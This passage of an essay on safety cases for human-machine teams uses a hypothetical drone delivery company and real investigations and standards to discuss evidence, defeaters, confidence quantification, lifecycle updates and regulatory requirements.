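Investigations like these can reveal how a team failed, which crash rates cannot. A table of collisions per million miles would not have shown that Uber's software lost track of an object whenever it reclassified the object. One well-documented case is enough to show that a safety argument contains a false assumption, whereas detecting a change in the crash rate requires many crashes.

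An investigator starts with a failure and works backwards, so the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. An engineer at Uber might have seen the software change its classification of objects many times a day without any harm. To decide whether these changes deserved attention, the engineer would have needed to know how often they came before a dangerous situation and how often before an ordinary one.

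Investigators can also disagree about the same recordings. In their final report on the 737 MAX crash, Ethiopia's investigators concentrated on the aircraft, and American and French officials objected that they had not examined the crew's performance enough. A designer who agrees with the officials may ask for better training, while one who agrees with the Ethiopian investigators may ask for a system that cannot act on a single sensor. The design change need not wait until the dispute over blame is settled, because a safer system would also protect a crew who made mistakes.

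Comparing accidents with ordinary operation would remove some of the guesswork. Imagine that the drone company examines ten crashes and finds that the operator had muted an alarm before eight of them. If operators mute an alarm on eight ordinary flights in ten as well, muting tells the company nothing about the cause. If they do so on only two in ten, flights with a muted alarm are

(0.8 / 0.2) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 16

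times as likely to crash as the others. Even then, muting may not be the cause, because operators might mute alarms mainly in storms, when there are more of them and flying is more dangerous anyway. The company could check by comparing only flights in similar weather.

An operating record would also need to include flights that nearly went wrong. The night before the Lion Air crash, three pilots survived a dangerous fault in the same aircraft. The next crew learned none of this, because the form the pilots filled in described some of the symptoms but left out what they had done to survive.

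## Safety cases that combine the evidence and are kept up to date

The Lion Air pilots' report would have been more useful if someone had compared it with Boeing's assumptions about how crews respond to a runaway stabiliser. A safety case makes such comparisons easier, because it lists the assumptions that safety depends on and links each one to its evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that engineers should start the case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired.

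### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "a drone low on charge lands before its battery fails". Evidence establishes facts, such as the results of landing tests. An argument explains why those facts support the claim.

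People often leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. The delivery company, for example, might support its claim with 500 good landings on a test field. Those landings are relevant to the delivery district only if the landing sites there resemble the field, and anyone writing out the argument would have to state that assumption and check it. Feakins and colleagues find this gap in a published outline of a safety case for an AI model. The outline attached evidence directly to the claim that the model posed no risk of new cyberattacks.

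Arguments can also combine evidence that can't be added up or averaged. For example, the proof that a drone can stop before a wall depended on an assumed braking rate. In a safety case, that assumption becomes a separate claim, which the company can support with braking tests in a tailwind. The tests assume a maximum wind speed, which the company needs weather records to support. The proof, the tests and the records each support a different claim, and the conclusion that the drone can stop before the wall depends on all three.

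Herd (2024) treats a safety case as a contract that leads from assumptions to guarantees. In symbols, for every situation *i*,

A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

Here A(*i*) means that the assumptions hold, M(*i*) is the machine's output and G is the guarantee the output must satisfy. No machine's output satisfies the guarantee in every situation. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, therefore ask for it to hold in a large enough share of situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Tests measure that share on a limited sample, and assurance uncertainty includes not knowing how far the measured share is from the true one.

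A claim about a team needs another term, *h*, for the operator's response. The guarantee becomes G(*i*, M(*i*), *h*), where *h* depends on the display, the workload, the operator's training and perhaps how monotonous the past hour was. Even if the drone's software detects every failing battery, the team might not land any of the drones in time.

Developers tend to neglect the wider system of work around the machine. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects in areas such as healthcare, shipping and farming, and found only one that had used a method for understanding that system. That project's researchers observed and interviewed staff before recommending how the Welsh ambulance service should use an AI tool. Another project predicted how fast drivers would take over from an automated car and called its framework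 "human-centred". Preston and colleagues disagree with the label because the project studied the interaction between driver and car but not the setting around it.

The University of York has published separate guidance for the two kinds of claim. AMLAS covers a machine-learning component, while SACE covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. Developers following SACE define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and describe how the system will operate safely before they turn to detailed requirements and design. They must also argue that the system stays safe if it leaves the intended context. SACE is a better starting point for the drone company, but Preston and colleagues want another framework that focuses on how people, technology and organisations interact.

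### A short case for the drone team

The company's main claim might be that its team is acceptably safe when delivering parcels in a mapped district, by day, in winds of up to 8 metres a second, with one operator for at most five drones. The part of the case that deals with batteries could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts have found the important battery hazards | Two separate hazard analyses and reports of near misses | The division of work has not changed |
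| Drones seldom run low on charge in flight | Battery tests and flight records | Batteries wear as they did in the tests |
| The monitor detects low charge early enough | Tests with worn batteries | No single fault misleads both voltage sensors |
| The operator orders a landing within 15 seconds in at least 90% of cases | Simulator trials and response times in service | Workload and training match the trials |
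| A drone that gets the order reaches a clear site | A proof of the route planner and landing tests | The map of landing sites is current |

The operator's claim relies on human mitigation, and its time limit needs its own justification. If a drone has 40 seconds of usable power after the alert, needs 20 to land and may lose 5 to a slow radio link, the operator has 15 seconds to act.

To support the 90% figure, the company could give each of 29 operators one unexpected alert in a simulator. If all of them respond in time, it can be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar operators would, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. To allow for one late response, it needs 46 operators and has to choose this design before the trial starts. The alert should come after a long quiet spell, with five drones in the air, and the simulated fault should look the same on the operator's screen as a real one.

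Even a perfect result would apply only to operators and shifts like those in the trial. The safety case therefore needs the company's rules on training, rest and staffing, and evidence that managers follow them. It also has to cover what happens in the other 10% of cases. If the drone starts landing by itself once the 15 seconds are up, for example, the safety case needs a further claim that it can find a clear site without help.

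### Writing objections into the case

Engineers who look only for supporting evidence can make almost any system appear safe, so some methods also require them to record objections, called *defeaters*. A defeater may be evidence against the claim itself, such as records of two alerts that operators missed last month. It may be a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a simulator clock that ran slow. It may also be a reason why accurate evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, the operators may have responded quickly in a trial but guessed beforehand that it would include an emergency.

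*Safe AI* (2022) describes *eliminative induction*, in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers eliminate reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. One version scores a claim by the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. Herd and Burton point out that a score of 3/5 does not mean 60% confidence. The company could raise its score to 8/10 by adding and eliminating five trivial defeaters, without addressing the guessed emergency.

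Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, which makes defeaters a permanent part of the case. Anyone reviewing the drone case could attach the objection about the trial to the 90% claim as a defeater. The company would then have to refute it with an argument and evidence, change the case, or keep it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It might refute the objection by repeating the trial unannounced during ordinary training sessions. The objection stays in the case, so a later reviewer can see how the company dealt with it and check whether the answer still holds.

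The aim in Assurance 2.0 is a safety case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. Nobody can be certain they have reached that point, but it is a useful target. Reviewers who ask "what could we learn next month that would make us stop flying?" are more likely to find a gap than reviewers who ask whether each part of the case has some evidence.

### Putting numbers on doubt

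Some researchers want to calculate how far the remaining doubts should reduce confidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by probabilities. The variables include how appropriate the training data are, how robust the model is and how much the tests cover. Engineers can revise the probabilities as operating data arrive, but many of the initial values will be little more than expert guesses.

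*Subjective logic* lets engineers say how much they don't know. An opinion about a claim has three parts, belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. After *r* successful tests and *s* failures,

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The expected success rate is *b* + *u*/2, since the method normally splits the unknown part evenly between success and failure. If engineers' belief in the source of the results is only *t*, they multiply *b* and *d* by *t* and add the amount removed to *u*.

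Herd and Burton tried this on a neural network that recognises traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall (the share of real cases that a model detects) of about 98%. Allowing for the small sample, they put the lower end of the 95% interval at 95.6%. Allowing also for errors in the model's confidence scores reduced this lower bound to 94%. When they also assumed that the data covered only 90% of the relevant combinations of conditions, the bound fell to about 70%.

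Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, combine opinions of this kind to judge how confidently engineers can say that a model meets a safety requirement. An example with invented numbers shows why a larger test does not remove the doubt. Suppose a model detects 39,800 of 40,000 pedestrians in its tests, a recall of 99.5%. The engineers put a belief of 0.995 in the labels and 0.99 in the representativeness of the tests, with the rest of each opinion uncertain. The formulas above then give

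*t* = 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.985

*b* ≈ 0.985 × 0.99495 ≈ 0.9801

*d* ≈ 0.985 × 0.0050 ≈ 0.0049

*u* = 1 − *b* − *d* ≈ 0.0150

expected recall = *b* + *u*/2 ≈ 0.9876

The doubts reduce the expected recall from 99.5% to 98.76% and the lower bound of the 95% interval from 99.4% to about 96.3%. If the target were 98%, the expected recall would meet it but the lower bound would not.

The interval is now as wide as it would be after about 131 fully trusted tests. Another million tests of the same kind would hardly narrow it, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the labels and the choice of tests. Reducing the combined doubt from 1.5% to 0.5%, perhaps by having a second team check the labels and by collecting images from neglected conditions, would raise the lower bound to about 98.2%.

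Doubt has an even larger effect when samples are small, as they typically are in trials with people. For the company's 29 successful operators, the method gives a 95% interval that starts at 88%. If the engineers put only 90% belief in the simulator as a stand-in for real shifts, it starts at 73%. Before recruiting more operators for the same simulator, the company should therefore find out how well the simulator's results predict behaviour on real shifts.

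### Keeping the case up to date

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. It divides scenarios according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for conditions that trigger hazards, change the design to reduce the known hazards, test the result and then search for hazards they don't yet know about. After release, they revisit the analysis if vehicles in service reveal new triggering conditions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this kind of life cycle to AI in road vehicles and covers training data, an assurance argument and checks during operation.

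Neither standard covers delivery drones, but the company could follow the same cycle by deciding in advance what would cast doubt on each assumption.

| Assumption | Warning sign in service | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One operator has at most five drones | A late flight overlaps with the next departure | Hold the departure |
| Operators respond to alerts as they did in the trials | Replies to routine messages become slower | Shorten shifts and repeat the trials |
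| The map of landing sites is current | A drone detects a crane that is not on the map | Close nearby sites until somebody has checked them |
| The software is the version tested | A supplier changes a component | Keep the old version until engineers have assessed the change |

The last assumption is harder to check than it looks. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on large models owned by other companies, which may change them without notice. A company that cannot prevent these changes can hardly claim that its earlier test results still apply to the current system.

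Operating data can also change the confidence in a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts with tests in which a network detected 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones. The results give an opinion with a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The method adds uncertainty for possible weaknesses in the test data, then updates the opinion during operation. *CUBICS* (2026) uses field data to update estimates separately for each type of situation, so good results in sunshine do not hide poor ones in rain.

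It is hard to know when the system has failed. A car that passes a cone without detecting it may record a normal trip if nothing happens. The records may also look normal when an operator overlooks a fault that turns out to be harmless. To count these misses, the company would need a second sensor or people to review a random sample of flights.

Human work can change even when the software and the weather do not. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a way to reassess that work. The process uses two tools, a Design Characteristics Diagram and a What's Next Diagram, to examine whether a design helps people anticipate what the machine will do and keep control in a range of scenarios. The results become claims in the safety case, together with the context in which they hold. Designers repeat the process at planned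 points in the system's life and when there are signs that an assumption has failed.

Suppose the drone company adds automatic rerouting around busy airspace. Assessors might find that operators can no longer predict which landing site a drone will choose, so the operators spend several of their 15 seconds looking for it on the map. A planned review would find this problem before release. If the company missed it, an unexpected rise in requests for location data would justify repeating the assessment early. The process is appealing because it looks for such problems before they cause accidents, but its value depends on assessors choosing scenarios that resemble the ones operators will face.

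Widening the operational design domain is a planned change of the same kind. If the company wants to fly in winds of up to 10 metres a second instead of 8, its evidence about training and map updates may still apply. The claims about battery use and landing accuracy need new evidence, and so do those about the operator, because a gust could now produce alerts on several drones at once. The company might begin with two drones per operator. After 300 flights in the new winds with no drone running low on charge, it could be 95% confident that drones run low on fewer than 1% of such flights. Those flights would provide little evidence about how operators would cope with five drones, so raising the limit again would be a separate stage with its own trials.

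Such stages are hard to define for a machine that keeps learning during operation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) argues that engineers would have to show that every possible change in the machine's behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. The company could instead collect data from its drones, train a new version separately and release it only after revising the safety case.

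### What regulators require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. At Level 1, the AI assists a person. At Level 2, it cooperates or collaborates with people and makes decisions or acts under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. The drone team would probably be at Level 2 while its operator actively oversees the flights, but it could move to Level 3 as the company adds drones and the operator has less time for each.

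EASA emphasises that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. To answer this, the drone company would need evidence like that from the trial with 29 operators, rather than a job description.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as a response to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The specifications cover human-AI teaming at Level 2. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan includes "acceptable means of compliance", which give companies one recognised way to meet a rule but leave them free to justify another.

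The agency also consulted on a new edition of its AI guidance between June and August 2026. According to EASA (2026), the new edition extends the guidance to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The drone company supervises its drones remotely, so this edition could eventually matter more to it than rules written for cockpits.

Adelard's report for Britain's nuclear regulator recommends analysing the whole system, including its human supervisors, before concentrating on the AI. It warns that operators may have to diagnose faults in the AI's behaviour as they emerge. A safety case that relies on operators to do this would need evidence that they can recognise a subtle fault in a system whose reasoning they cannot see.

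Earlier military work includes *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (Allsopp, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which reported interim research for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on which types of safety argument such systems need. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not set a pass mark for the performance of a human-machine team.

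These texts have very different legal force:

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Binding law with duties that apply in stages; aviation authorities must fit it together with aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 and EASA's new AI guidance | Still proposals in September 2026 |
| Section 25.1302 of the US aviation regulations | Binding for large aeroplanes, but not for small drones |
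| Conditions of British nuclear site licences | Binding; they require safety cases but contain no specific rules for human-AI teams |
| Adelard's report | Advice to the regulator, not a rule |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Defense Department |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and SACE | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |

A company could therefore comply with every binding rule and still have no agreed standard for how reliable its operator must be. The regulator would have to judge the argument for 90% on its merits.

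### Paper safety, false precision and learning from harm

Critics of safety cases fear that companies will write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, partly because it had flown for so long. They missed serious fire hazards that the exercise should have exposed. A diagram full of well-organised claims can make this kind of confirmation bias harder to notice.

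Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change how people thought about them. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected that idea. They call a case that merely approves its conclusion "paper safety", and argue that the remedy is to base the case on hazard analysis and risk management throughout development. Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases for advanced AI have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues give him the same reply, and describe a proper safety case as largely a way to collect evidence about risks.

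That reply describes a good safety case but does not ensure that companies will produce one. Recording defeaters helps, especially if the reviewers do not work for the project and can delay a release. Herd and Burton also cite a method by Ayoub and colleagues that scores the ways evidence is insufficient as well as the ways it is sufficient. With these practices, the Nimrod team would have had to look for reasons to think the aircraft was dangerous, and "it has flown for decades" would not have been accepted in place of an analysis of the fuel system.

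Confidence numbers can also mislead because the same doubts can mean different things. If 0.5% of the labels for the earlier model with 99.5% recall are wrong and its tests omit 1% of real situations, its recall cannot be much below 98.0%, even if every wrong label hides a failure and the model fails in every omitted situation. But the engineers might instead mean that there is a 1.5% chance that the tests are worthless and the true recall could be anything. They can then be 97.5% confident that recall is above about 99.4%, with a 1% chance that it is below 67%. Subjective logic gives a lower bound of 96.3%, which matches neither interpretation.

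Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well such results capture the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the numbers are more useful for comparing remedies than for approving a system. They correctly show that better labels would help more than another million tests, but a model with a score of 96.3% will not necessarily detect 96.3% of pedestrians.

Updating a case from service records also raises an ethical objection, since some of the lessons may come from people the system has injured. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) supports refining the evidence after deployment, and with incomplete information a company cannot learn everything beforehand. But a plan to learn later cannot replace evidence the company needs before deployment. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aerospace, where an aircraft is ready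 for service because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it did not crash in tests.

The company can also learn from events that come well before an injury. If a low battery injures someone on one flight in a million but an operator responds late on one flight in a thousand, late responses will give the company about a thousand times as many chances to notice a problem. Before each expansion, the company should write down how many late responses would make it return to the previous limit, and give somebody outside the delivery business the authority to enforce that threshold.
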